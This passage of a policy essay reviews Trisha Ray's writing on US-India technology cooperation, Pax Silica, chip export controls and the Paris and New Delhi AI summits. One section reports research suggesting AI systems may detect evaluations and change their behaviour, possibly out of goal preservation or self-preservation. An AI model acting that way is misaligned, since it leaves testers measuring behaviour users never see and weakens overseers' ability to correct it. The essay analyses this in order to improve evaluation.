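They also acknowledged that they measured progress against joint statements, which officials have an incentive to "pad", and that they had taken part in many iCET discussions themselves. Some of the deals they counted were older than iCET, and they said they could not tell whether those would have gone ahead without it. Ray's case shares the first of these weaknesses, since most of her evidence of progress consists of announcements.

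A difference in motive is a more serious problem for Ray's optimism. Chaudhuri and Bhandari found that some people in Washington judged iCET by whether India could help the United States beat China, while India mainly wanted economic development. A chip-packaging plant serves both purposes, but a demand that India line up with American policy on China would serve only the first.

### The second Trump administration

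Trump and Modi introduced successors to iCET in February 2025, soon after Biden left office, according to *Pax Silica Will Under-Deliver without Further Steps*, from ORF America, the Observer Research Foundation's Washington affiliate. One is TRUST, short for Transforming the Relationship Utilizing Strategic Technology. Much of the work continued. *Sustaining Momentum in U.S.-India Technology Ties*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, reports that chip factories in India are moving from approval to construction. Cooperation in the Quad also continued. Its foreign ministers launched a critical minerals initiative in July 2025, three months after China began requiring licences for some rare earth exports, according to The Diplomat's *The Quad’s Role Amid China-US Tech Competition*.

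Ray had expected the institutions to survive a change of government, and they largely did, but she did not foresee how much the politics around them would worsen. In August 2025 the United States raised its tariff on many Indian goods to 50 percent, and in September it announced a $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas, most of which go to Indians. In her 2024 brief, Ray had treated tariffs and immigration as irritants in a relationship that was still maturing, but a year later they were central to it.

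### What Pax Silica lacks

The administration's main AI supply-chain project is Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025. *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (Ray, 2026) placed it in a longer history of American policy, which has had a "protect" track that keeps advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from rivals and a "promote" track that builds supply chains with friendly countries.

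Ray thought Pax Silica differed from earlier efforts because it chooses members for what they can contribute. Japan and South Korea manufacture chips, Australia has minerals, and the Gulf states have energy and capital. It also covers the whole supply chain, from mines to data centres, and promises members a prosperous economic order instead of only telling them to avoid China. Byrappa, Buzna and Kovats (2026), writing for a Hungarian foreign policy institute, describe its aim more bluntly as a "China-free" ecosystem. Ray acknowledged that it could move in that direction, since Trump's supporters in the technology industry disagree about China, and she expected some partners to hesitate if it did.

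India was not among the launch participants listed in FGS Global's *Inaugural critical minerals summit spotlights US drive to secure supply chains*, but it has since joined. By April 2026 Ray counted it as a member that offers engineering talent and growing capacity to process minerals. Her article dates all eleven signatories to the December announcement, but eleven is probably the later total, because it matches the United States plus the ten members she describes, including India. Taiwan and the Netherlands, which are indispensable for making advanced chips, take part but have not signed.

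The first shortage Ray identified is of minerals. Members still depend on outsiders for raw materials, and Australia and India cannot fill the gap. If the United States signs agreements with mining countries but ships their ore elsewhere for processing, those countries gain little and China can offer them more. Like Ray, Byrappa and colleagues see a "refinery bottleneck". Ray proposed a fund to build refineries in the countries that mine the ore. She did not say how large it should be or who would pay, although at least three members have pledged money from their sovereign wealth funds.

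Washington has since moved some way towards her position, but through a separate body. In July 2026 the members of FORGE, a US-led forum on critical minerals, set up a working group to find investment for mining, processing and recycling, according to Resources for the Future (2026). Ray had warned against separating minerals policy from AI policy in this way. ORF America's *An Unstructured U.S. Critical Mineral Strategy Takes Shape* similarly criticises a "scattershot approach" and calls for fair terms for mineral producers in the Global South.

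Skilled workers are also in short supply. Chip factories need clean-room engineers and materials scientists, and data centres need power-plant operators. Ray proposes an agreement to let skilled workers move among the members, with shared recognition of credentials and jointly funded training. This extends her 2024 proposal from two countries to the whole coalition. The idea is attractive to New Delhi because India would have the most workers to send. For the same reason, it is difficult for an administration that had just made skilled visas much more expensive.

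Pax Silica offers members "concierge" help in buying American AI products, but a product built for the American market may not meet another market's rules. Ray therefore suggested that the coalition could adopt common standards and become "a de facto global AI regulatory zone". This is the least developed of her proposals. She did not say what the common rules would contain, and Sweden, a member, has to apply the European Union's AI Act whatever the coalition decides.

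These proposals would be hard to carry out under what Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* calls a non-binding declaration with no new semiconductor policies. A refinery fund needs money, and a mobility agreement needs changes in immigration law. ORF America points out that investments in chips and minerals often take five to ten years, while the administration had three left. Ray ended with the same concern, saying that members must see value in the coalition "beyond the next three years".

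### Export controls and the contest with China

Ray has written much less about export controls than about partnerships. She covers them mostly in passing and does not assess in detail whether they have slowed China down. Her longest discussion is in *US-India Technology Sharing*, a 2023 essay for Stanford's Hoover Institution written with Rajeswari Rajagopalan, then her director at the Observer Research Foundation. They warned that China could have the largest share of chip manufacturing by 2030, and argued that joint action against China works better than separate national measures, such as India's TikTok ban and exclusion of Huawei or the United States' restrictions on chip exports. They wanted Washington to move some manufacturing to India and supply the technology for it, a policy known as friendshoring.

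They wrote that the United States produced 4-nanometre chips while China was at 12 nanometres (smaller numbers mean more advanced chips). This overstated the gap. American companies designed 4-nanometre chips, but factories in Taiwan made most of them. In a footnote, they noted Chinese claims to have reached 7 nanometres. Later in 2023, Huawei sold a phone with a 7-nanometre chip made in China.

Controls aimed at China can also hurt India. In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework sorted countries into three tiers for access to AI chips. It put India, which had received top-tier trade status in 2018, in the second tier with Singapore and the UAE. Ray's Pax Silica article explained that these countries objected to having to stay at least a generation behind the frontier. The Trump administration dropped the framework, but Ray found that its own AI export programme still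 appeared to bar foreign companies from the consortia that sell American AI abroad. Indian companies can buy under such a programme, but they cannot do what India wants most, which is to become suppliers.

In a signed answer for the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* (August 2025), a group article on the American and Chinese AI action plans, Ray argued that the White House, by aiming for dominance, undervalued its power to set the agenda in international bodies, which includes the power to keep subjects off it. China was proposing a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, and Ray suggested that China might soon launch "an ICANN for AI", after the body that coordinates internet domain names. China, India and the other BRICS countries had long objected to ICANN because they thought the United States controlled it. The comparison fits the politics better than the technology.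 Every website needs an address that the rest of the internet recognises, but a country can use AI without permission from any central body. A Chinese organisation would therefore have to attract members with money, models or training.

Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia in November 2026 amid an alleged espionage incident, as Bomey (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang's implosion at Nvidia leaves trail of collateral damage*. Ray's DFRLab profile lists Atlantic Council's *What Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit means for Washington, Wall Street, and Beijing* (2026) but credits it to the organisation as a whole, so it is not evidence of Ray's own views. Huang was back at the company by November 24, according to Atlantic Council's *Huang is back at Nvidia* (2026), which reports calls in Congress for a tougher crackdown on chip exports to China. India has a stake in how Congress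 writes any new rules, because the last attempt at a worldwide system of chip export controls limited India's access to chips too.

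## The Global South, AI summits and AI safety

In Ray's account, developing countries gain influence over AI rules mainly by hosting the meetings where governments discuss them and by building systems that other countries want to copy. Since 2025 she has added the condition that these systems must be safe for the people who rely on them.

### From Bletchley to Paris

In April 2021, Ray took part in an online session on inclusion at the International Congress for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence. According to the Carnegie Council's *Meaningful Inclusivity in Governing the AI Revolution* (2021), the speakers discussed who has to take part in governing AI, why inclusion must be "meaningful", and how to encourage cooperation. The word "meaningful" matters because a government can attend a summit without affecting it. At the Seoul summit in 2024, ten countries and the European Union,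 but not India, agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes like Britain's. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* (2026) notes that these were still largely countries of the Global North.

Ray thought the Paris summit of February 2025 had changed the role of developing countries. In *At the Paris AI Action Summit, the Global South rises*, an article for the Atlantic Council, she wrote that they had become "architects" of the emerging AI order. France had invited ninety countries and made India co-chair. Ray counted sixty signatories to the final statement, including the African Union. Macron launched Current AI, a $400 million fund for public-interest AI with backers in India, Chile, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria as well as Europe.

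She gave several reasons why France wanted India as a partner. The two governments had signed an agreement on digital cooperation in 2023, and both worried that a few companies controlled every stage of generative AI, from chips and data to finished applications. India also wanted its own models, partly because Biden's chip export framework limited its access to foreign technology. (Ray mistakenly put India in the framework's lowest tier.) India's 2025 budget gave the IndiaAI Mission, the government's main AI programme, about $230 million. This was a record for India but less than a tenth of the cost of Micron's chip-packaging plant in Gujarat.

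Ray concluded that a summit's success depends on its host's commitment, resources and priorities, which also determine how far the guests support the result. Other accounts of the Paris summit agree that the host mattered, but suggest that a host can get what it wants from a summit that achieves little for anyone else. CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit* reports that Macron used the event to present France as Europe's leader in AI, and that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called it a "missed opportunity". Ray's colleagues, in DFRLab's *At the AI Action Summit, bragging rights for hosts* (2025), compared hosting a summit to hosting the Olympic Games and noted that only governments had supplied the content of the communiqué.

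The United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration at the Paris summit. Ray warned that countries that stay out risk isolating themselves as a global consensus forms. This was a bold claim to make about the United States, whose companies led the industry, and the next summit tested it.

### Why India chose "impact"

In November 2025 Ray set out what to expect from New Delhi in another article for the Atlantic Council, *Safety should be front and center in India's vision for its AI Impact Summit*. She compared India's task to the three-body problem in physics, in which three objects pull on one another, making their paths very hard to predict, because India had to maintain political momentum, agreement among the participants and practical work at the same time. She wrote that many initiatives fail when governments have to turn consensus into real commitments.

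The word "Impact" also suits countries that cannot afford to compete for the lead in AI. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at India's technology ministry, had said that AI was probably the Global South's last chance to become rich before its population ages. Such countries need AI to improve farming or health care soon, whether or not they ever build the most powerful models. India organised the summit around seven themes, which it called "chakras". Ray read them as intended both to keep governments acting on problems that no country can solve alone and to establish that poorer countries need fair access to computing power before they can take part.

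She saw India's techno-legal approach in the summit's design. Under this approach, engineers build regulation into a system so that compliance does not depend on a separate department. India's model for it is digital public infrastructure, the shared systems for identity, payments and data exchange known as the India Stack. Ray's example is the "consent manager", an institution that acts as an intermediary between a person and the organisations that hold or want their data. If a lender asks to see someone's bank records, the request goes through the consent manager, and the records should move only if the person agrees.

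This works well for consent because software can check whether somebody has said yes. It is harder to apply to AI because software cannot check whether a diagnosis was careless or a forecast misled a farmer, which people may not know until months later. The techno-legal approach can control who gets data and record what a system did, but someone still has to decide what counts as harm and who pays for it. India is reluctant to regulate heavily, as it is with autonomous weapons, and this leaves much of that undecided.

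Ray described the result as a hybrid in which governments help create AI instead of only buying and regulating it, and intervene narrowly in sectors such as health care, agriculture and education. She contrasted it with the American approach, in which a handful of very large companies take the lead. She expected India to launch "sovereign" models at the summit, reportedly trained on Indian data and hosted on Indian cloud services. The contrast is real but not complete, because one of the projects she named, BharatGen, counts the American company IBM among its partners.

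### Safety under every theme

"Safe and Trusted AI" was one of the seven chakras. Ray objected to treating safety as a separate theme because she thinks the other themes depend on it. In *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks*, she and Wendy Hall had already called AI safety "another moon shot", and they meant safety from present harms as well as future ones.

In an argument about testing, Ray quoted the October 2025 update to the International AI Safety Report, which the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads, on some research suggesting that AI systems may be able to detect when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour. She attributed this to goal preservation (a system's tendency to maintain its core objectives) and self-preservation (its tendency to avoid shutdown or replacement). This explanation is her own and goes well beyond the sentence she quoted. A model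 might behave differently in a test for a more mundane reason, such as having learned during training that questions in a certain format call for a certain kind of answer.

Either way, a government that tests a model before release may be measuring behaviour that users will never see, but the remedy depends on the cause. More realistic tests should help if the model has only learned to recognise the format of a test. If it behaves well to avoid being modified, it has a reason to detect any remaining sign of a test, and evaluators would need other evidence, such as data from monitoring the model in use.

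India's body for this work is the IndiaAI Safety Institute, which Ray found "notably absent" from the summit's agenda. She dated its launch to March 2024, which is probably too early, because the Indian cabinet approved the wider IndiaAI Mission that month and the government announced the institute in January 2025. The institute is a virtual organisation with a hub and separate cells for particular tasks. The IndiaAI Mission also supports thirteen safety projects. Ray singled out one at the Indian Institute of Technology in Jodhpur on "machine unlearning", which aims to remove the effect of incorrect or harmful training data from a model without fully retraining it.

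Her other argument is about ordinary use. She imagines a system that advises smallholder farmers on pests and on which crops to plant. Developers usually train such a system to minimise its average error. But some errors cause farmers larger losses than others, and the worst losses come in extreme seasons, for which the system has the fewest training examples.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the rains fail in one season out of ten. A farmer can plant a water-intensive crop, which earns $100 in a normal season but loses $400 in a drought, or a drought-tolerant crop, which earns $60 in a normal season and $20 in a drought. One model forecasts normal rain every time. It is right in nine seasons out of ten, and a farmer who follows it always plants the water-intensive crop and makes $500 over the ten seasons. A second model forecasts the drought correctly but also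 raises two false alarms, so it is right in only eight seasons. A farmer who follows it plants the drought-tolerant crop three times and makes $840.

The less accurate model is much better for the farmer, and the total understates the difference, because a family that loses $400 in the second year may have to sell its land and stop farming before the tenth. A model that gave the chance of drought as a percentage would be even more useful, since the farmer could plant some of each crop. Ray argues that a confidently wrong forecast can do more damage than a tentative one that turns out right.

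The example is a good argument for putting safety into every theme, because nobody would find this fault by reading general safety principles. The developer has to know how a drought affects a smallholder. But a fault in a crop model is a different kind of problem from a model that behaves differently under evaluation. Developers can check a crop model against records of past droughts, but they cannot rely on that sort of check if a model responds to being checked. Ray treats both problems as reasons for "safety", and a government could make real progress on the first while learning almost nothing about the second.

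### Talent and "pathways, not pilots"

Ray's next two articles were about getting people to use AI. In *How India’s AI talent playbook can provide a blueprint*, Ray (2026) reported on a panel discussion that the Atlantic Council held with the Indian embassy. Martijn Rasser, of the Special Competitive Studies Project in Washington, described the world's AI talent as a pyramid with about ten thousand elite researchers at the top, most of whom work in the United States and China. Emerging economies have a better chance lower down, where companies need product managers and people who know a trade well enough to see where AI would help. Peter Lovelock, of the consultancy Access Partnership, said that governments were making policy with old surveys, and that measuring how many people use AI reveals little about its effect on the economy.

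Ray therefore made four proposals for the summit. Schools should put AI tools directly in students' hands. Governments should create an AI Diffusion Index that uses up-to-date data to track how far AI has become part of industry and public services. They should treat internet access and cybersecurity training as part of workforce policy. They should also be the "first user" of AI in agriculture, health care and education.

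The index is the most useful of these, because it could show whether the other three work. The "first user" idea is riskier than the article suggests. People who depend on public services often cannot go elsewhere if the software is bad, and a ministry that has staked its reputation on a system is poorly placed to judge it. India's advantage in talent is also less secure than the word "blueprint" implies. In *India's AI playbook*, published that July, Ray warned that AI could disrupt the growth in services that made the Indian software industry a route to a better life, if workers lack the skills to use it or companies cannot absorb them.

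Keyzom Ngodup Massally of the UN Development Programme and Shalini Kapoor of the Indian non-profit Ekstep Foundation co-wrote *The AI Impact Summit must focus on pathways, not pilots*, an Atlantic Council article published in February 2026. They argued that most of the developing world is in "pilot purgatory", where trials succeed technically but go no further because staff do not trust them, nobody knows who is accountable for them, or the organisation keeps its old process running alongside.

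Their remedy separates "verticals", which are applications for one sector, from "horizontals", the shared components that many applications need, such as translation, voice interfaces, safeguards and affordable computing power. Shared components lower the cost of each new project because it doesn't have to build its own. AI4Bharat, a laboratory at the Indian Institute of Technology in Madras, has released speech models and data for twenty-two Indian languages that anyone can build on. Crane AI Labs, a Ugandan start-up, adapted a small Google model with text that Swahili experts had checked, and wrote a test of Ugandan cultural knowledge that the British government added to its library of AI evaluations.

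The Ugandan case supports Ray's larger argument better than anything in the Paris article, since a small company in a poor country wrote a standard that a rich country adopted. It also shows the limits of independence, because the underlying model came from Google. The evidence for pilot purgatory is weaker. The article cites research that up to 30 percent of generative AI projects end after the proof of concept, which means that at least 70 percent do not. It is also uncertain whether shared infrastructure will produce the expected benefits. Ray's Paris article noted that the International AI Safety Report found too little evidence that spending on infrastructure and training in poorer countries narrows the gap in AI research. Adoption is an easier goal than research, but the claim that shared infrastructure promotes it also needs evidence.

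### What the New Delhi summit produced

The summit, held from February 16 to 20, 2026, was the first in the series to take place in the Global South, according to the South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026). On adoption, it largely did what Ray had hoped. One session, "From Pilots to Population", reached nearly the same conclusions as Ray's article, according to *India AI Impact Summit 2026 Session Highlights Pathways to Scale AI*, a blog post from NeGD, the Indian government's digital agency. Digital Watch's *Building Scalable AI Through Global South Partnerships* reports that Krishnan announced India would share AI infrastructure and models with other developing countries. Kapoor was also helping to organise an effort to create 100 "diffusion pathways" by 2030, so the overlap with the article is probably due more to its authors' part in the summit than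 to the article's influence.

The United States signed the summit's main text, the Delhi Declaration, after refusing to sign the Paris summit's declaration a year earlier. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) takes this as a sign that Washington may support voluntary, non-binding cooperation while still opposing formal global governance of AI. American officials also used the summit to promote American chips, cloud services and models as a way for partners to build "sovereign" AI, an approach similar to that of the Pax Silica coalition.

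This both supports and weakens Ray's claim about hosts. India's priorities did shape the agenda, and *From Safety to Impact* (Bhatt, 2026) also found that the emphasis had shifted decisively to adoption and development. But the support of the United States, the most important guest, seems to have depended at least as much on what the text required of it. It endorsed a document that imposed no obligations, at an event where it could sell its products. Harm from isolation did not bring it back. Hosting is also temporary. Switzerland, a rich country, holds the next summit, and India's agenda will last only if the shared models and pathways do.

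Several critics thought the summit had neglected safety. *Reframing Impact*, an essay published before the summit opened by the AI Now Institute, an American research group, argued that the original idea of a safety summit had been diluted, first into "action" and then into "impact". Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* described a clear move from governance and safety towards innovation and national champions. It added that a government that builds essential services on systems it cannot audit has gained a marketing slogan, not sovereignty. *Empty rhetoric of AI summits is failing the public*, an opinion article in the Indian newspaper Deccan Herald, was harsher, saying the aim had been to drive adoption "and nothing more".

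In *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?*, a Carnegie India podcast, Singh and Ravindran (2026) dispute the view that India had abandoned safety and ignored the risks of the most advanced models. Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology in Madras, co-chaired the summit's working group on Safe and Trusted AI, so he knows what it did and has an interest in defending it.

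He and the critics may both be right. The summit did not leave safety out, since it had a working group on the subject with a serious co-chair. But the critics mostly object to the priority safety received, and one group among seven can do good work while the rest of the event is about something else. Ray's standard is stricter than either, because it requires the groups on farming, health and education to deal with safety too, however good the safety group's work is. Better evidence would be whether developers had to show how India's showcase applications perform in a drought year, or in similarly difficult conditions in a clinic or a school.

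### Sovereignty, self-regulation and human judgment

On November 19, 2025, Ray also spoke on a panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across the full range of mental work. She was joined by Michael Breen of Anthropic and Jimena Viveros, who heads the AI company IQuilibriumAI. According to the Carnegie Council's *Geopolitics in an Era of AGI* (2025), the panel was about how AGI would affect sovereignty and self-determination, on which the international system has rested for eighty years. Ray's articles usually define sovereignty by who owns the models, data and computers. With AGI, a state might own all three and still leave its important decisions to the system.

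In October, Ray (2026) argued in *What could make AI self-regulation work?* that a new AI accord would need binding enforcement or federal oversight to support the industry's voluntary self-regulation. The accord is most likely the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a voluntary document from the White House and leading AI companies. Her article came out three days after technology executives attended a White House lunch, and other Washington think tanks were discussing the commitment within days.

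Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called the commitment a positive step in many ways but said it left questions open. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objected that it lets the companies decide how much oversight they receive. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* argued, much as Ray does, that self-regulation can work if the government takes part.

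The case for enforcement is strong because a company that keeps a promise that slows its work loses time to a rival that breaks it. Ray's Paris article had already noted this pressure, citing the International AI Safety Report's warning that companies and governments may put safety second to stay ahead. Oversight is no substitute for enforcement, since an agency that can inspect a company but not punish it may only document the broken promise. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* reported in July 2026 that the industry and the administration might agree on a body that combines the two, like FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. FINRA can fine or expel its members, and a federal agency supervises it. Even a body like that would answer to Americans, though people in India and Kenya use the same AI models.

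A month later, in *AI agents promise a life free from friction*, Ray (2026) warned that the convenience of AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, could come at the expense of human judgment. AI systems give fluent answers without showing how uncertain those answers are or how they were reached, which can make users more confident than they should be. The farmer relying on an AI forecast faces the same problem, and an agent may also offer to order the seed.

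Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, go further, arguing that today's agents are hard to supervise by design and that long use of them erodes the skills a supervisor needs. Companies tell users to double-check an agent's work but give them almost no way to do it. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to build agents that support critical judgment, and employers to adopt procedures that keep people in practice.

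If they are right, it will not be enough for AI systems to admit uncertainty. People will also need time to question a system's answers, and reason to think that someone wants them to. The Israeli officers who approved Lavender's targets knew that it made mistakes, but they still spent only seconds on each target.
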